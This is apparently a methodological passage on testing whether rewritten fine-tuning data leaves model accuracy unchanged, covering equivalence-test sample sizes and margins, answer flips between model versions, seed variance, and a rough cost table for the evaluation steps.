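With $p_d = 0.14$, the typical value Singh found on the MMLU knowledge test, a margin of 2 points requires about 3,000 questions. Singh's figure is 2,164 because the paper's formula has 0.842 in place of 1.282. With 0.842, each of the two tests has an 80 percent chance of success, but the chance that both succeed is only 60 percent. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions, so a margin of 1 point would require about 12,000. Ibrahim and colleagues used 1,625 questions across their four tests, which would be enough for a margin of about 2.7 points at the same $p_d$.

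The margin should reflect what matters to users, and the developer has to set it before seeing the results. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allowed a difference of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, because this was only about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and smaller than the typical disagreement between annotators. A developer of a medical chatbot might instead base the margin on how many additional wrong answers doctors would tolerate. Margins are rarely set this carefully. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

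Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 points on school mathematics, but 9.1 percent of answers went from right to wrong between them and 8.5 percent went from wrong to right. Learner-level neutrality concerns the answer to every question in $Q$, so a developer should report these changes as well as the average. Some answers will change between any two training runs, so the developer should compare the number of changes with the number between runs that differ only in random seed.

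The average score also depends on the training seed. An equivalence test on one pair of models shows only that those two are close, whereas a claim about the rewriting has to hold for other training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, five runs on each version give a 90 percent interval of about ±0.6 points for the difference in averages, from seed variation alone. An interval that wide can fit within an equivalence margin of 2 points but not one of 0.5.

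### What each step costs

The costs below are rough estimates for a dataset the size of the one in the warmth study.

| Step | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claim lists | 299 answers at five minutes each | 25 hours of work |
| Blind readers | 50 answers in two versions, ten readers for each version, one minute per reading | 17 hours of work |
| Matched models | Four versions with five seeds each | 20 training runs |
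| Equivalence tests | 3,000 questions for every model | 60,000 answers to generate and score |

The training runs need little compute. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned their open models on a server with two Nvidia H100 chips, or three for the largest model. If each conversation is one training example, two passes over their 1,617 conversations come to at most about 3.3 million tokens, so a run probably takes between a few minutes and a few hours. Scoring 60,000 answers requires an automatic judge, and people then have to check a sample of its scores.

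Doing the steps in this order makes sense because the early ones find problems that are easy to fix. If the developer sees from the claim lists that the rewriter keeps changing "may" to "will", they can correct the prompt and rewrite the answers before training 20 models on them.
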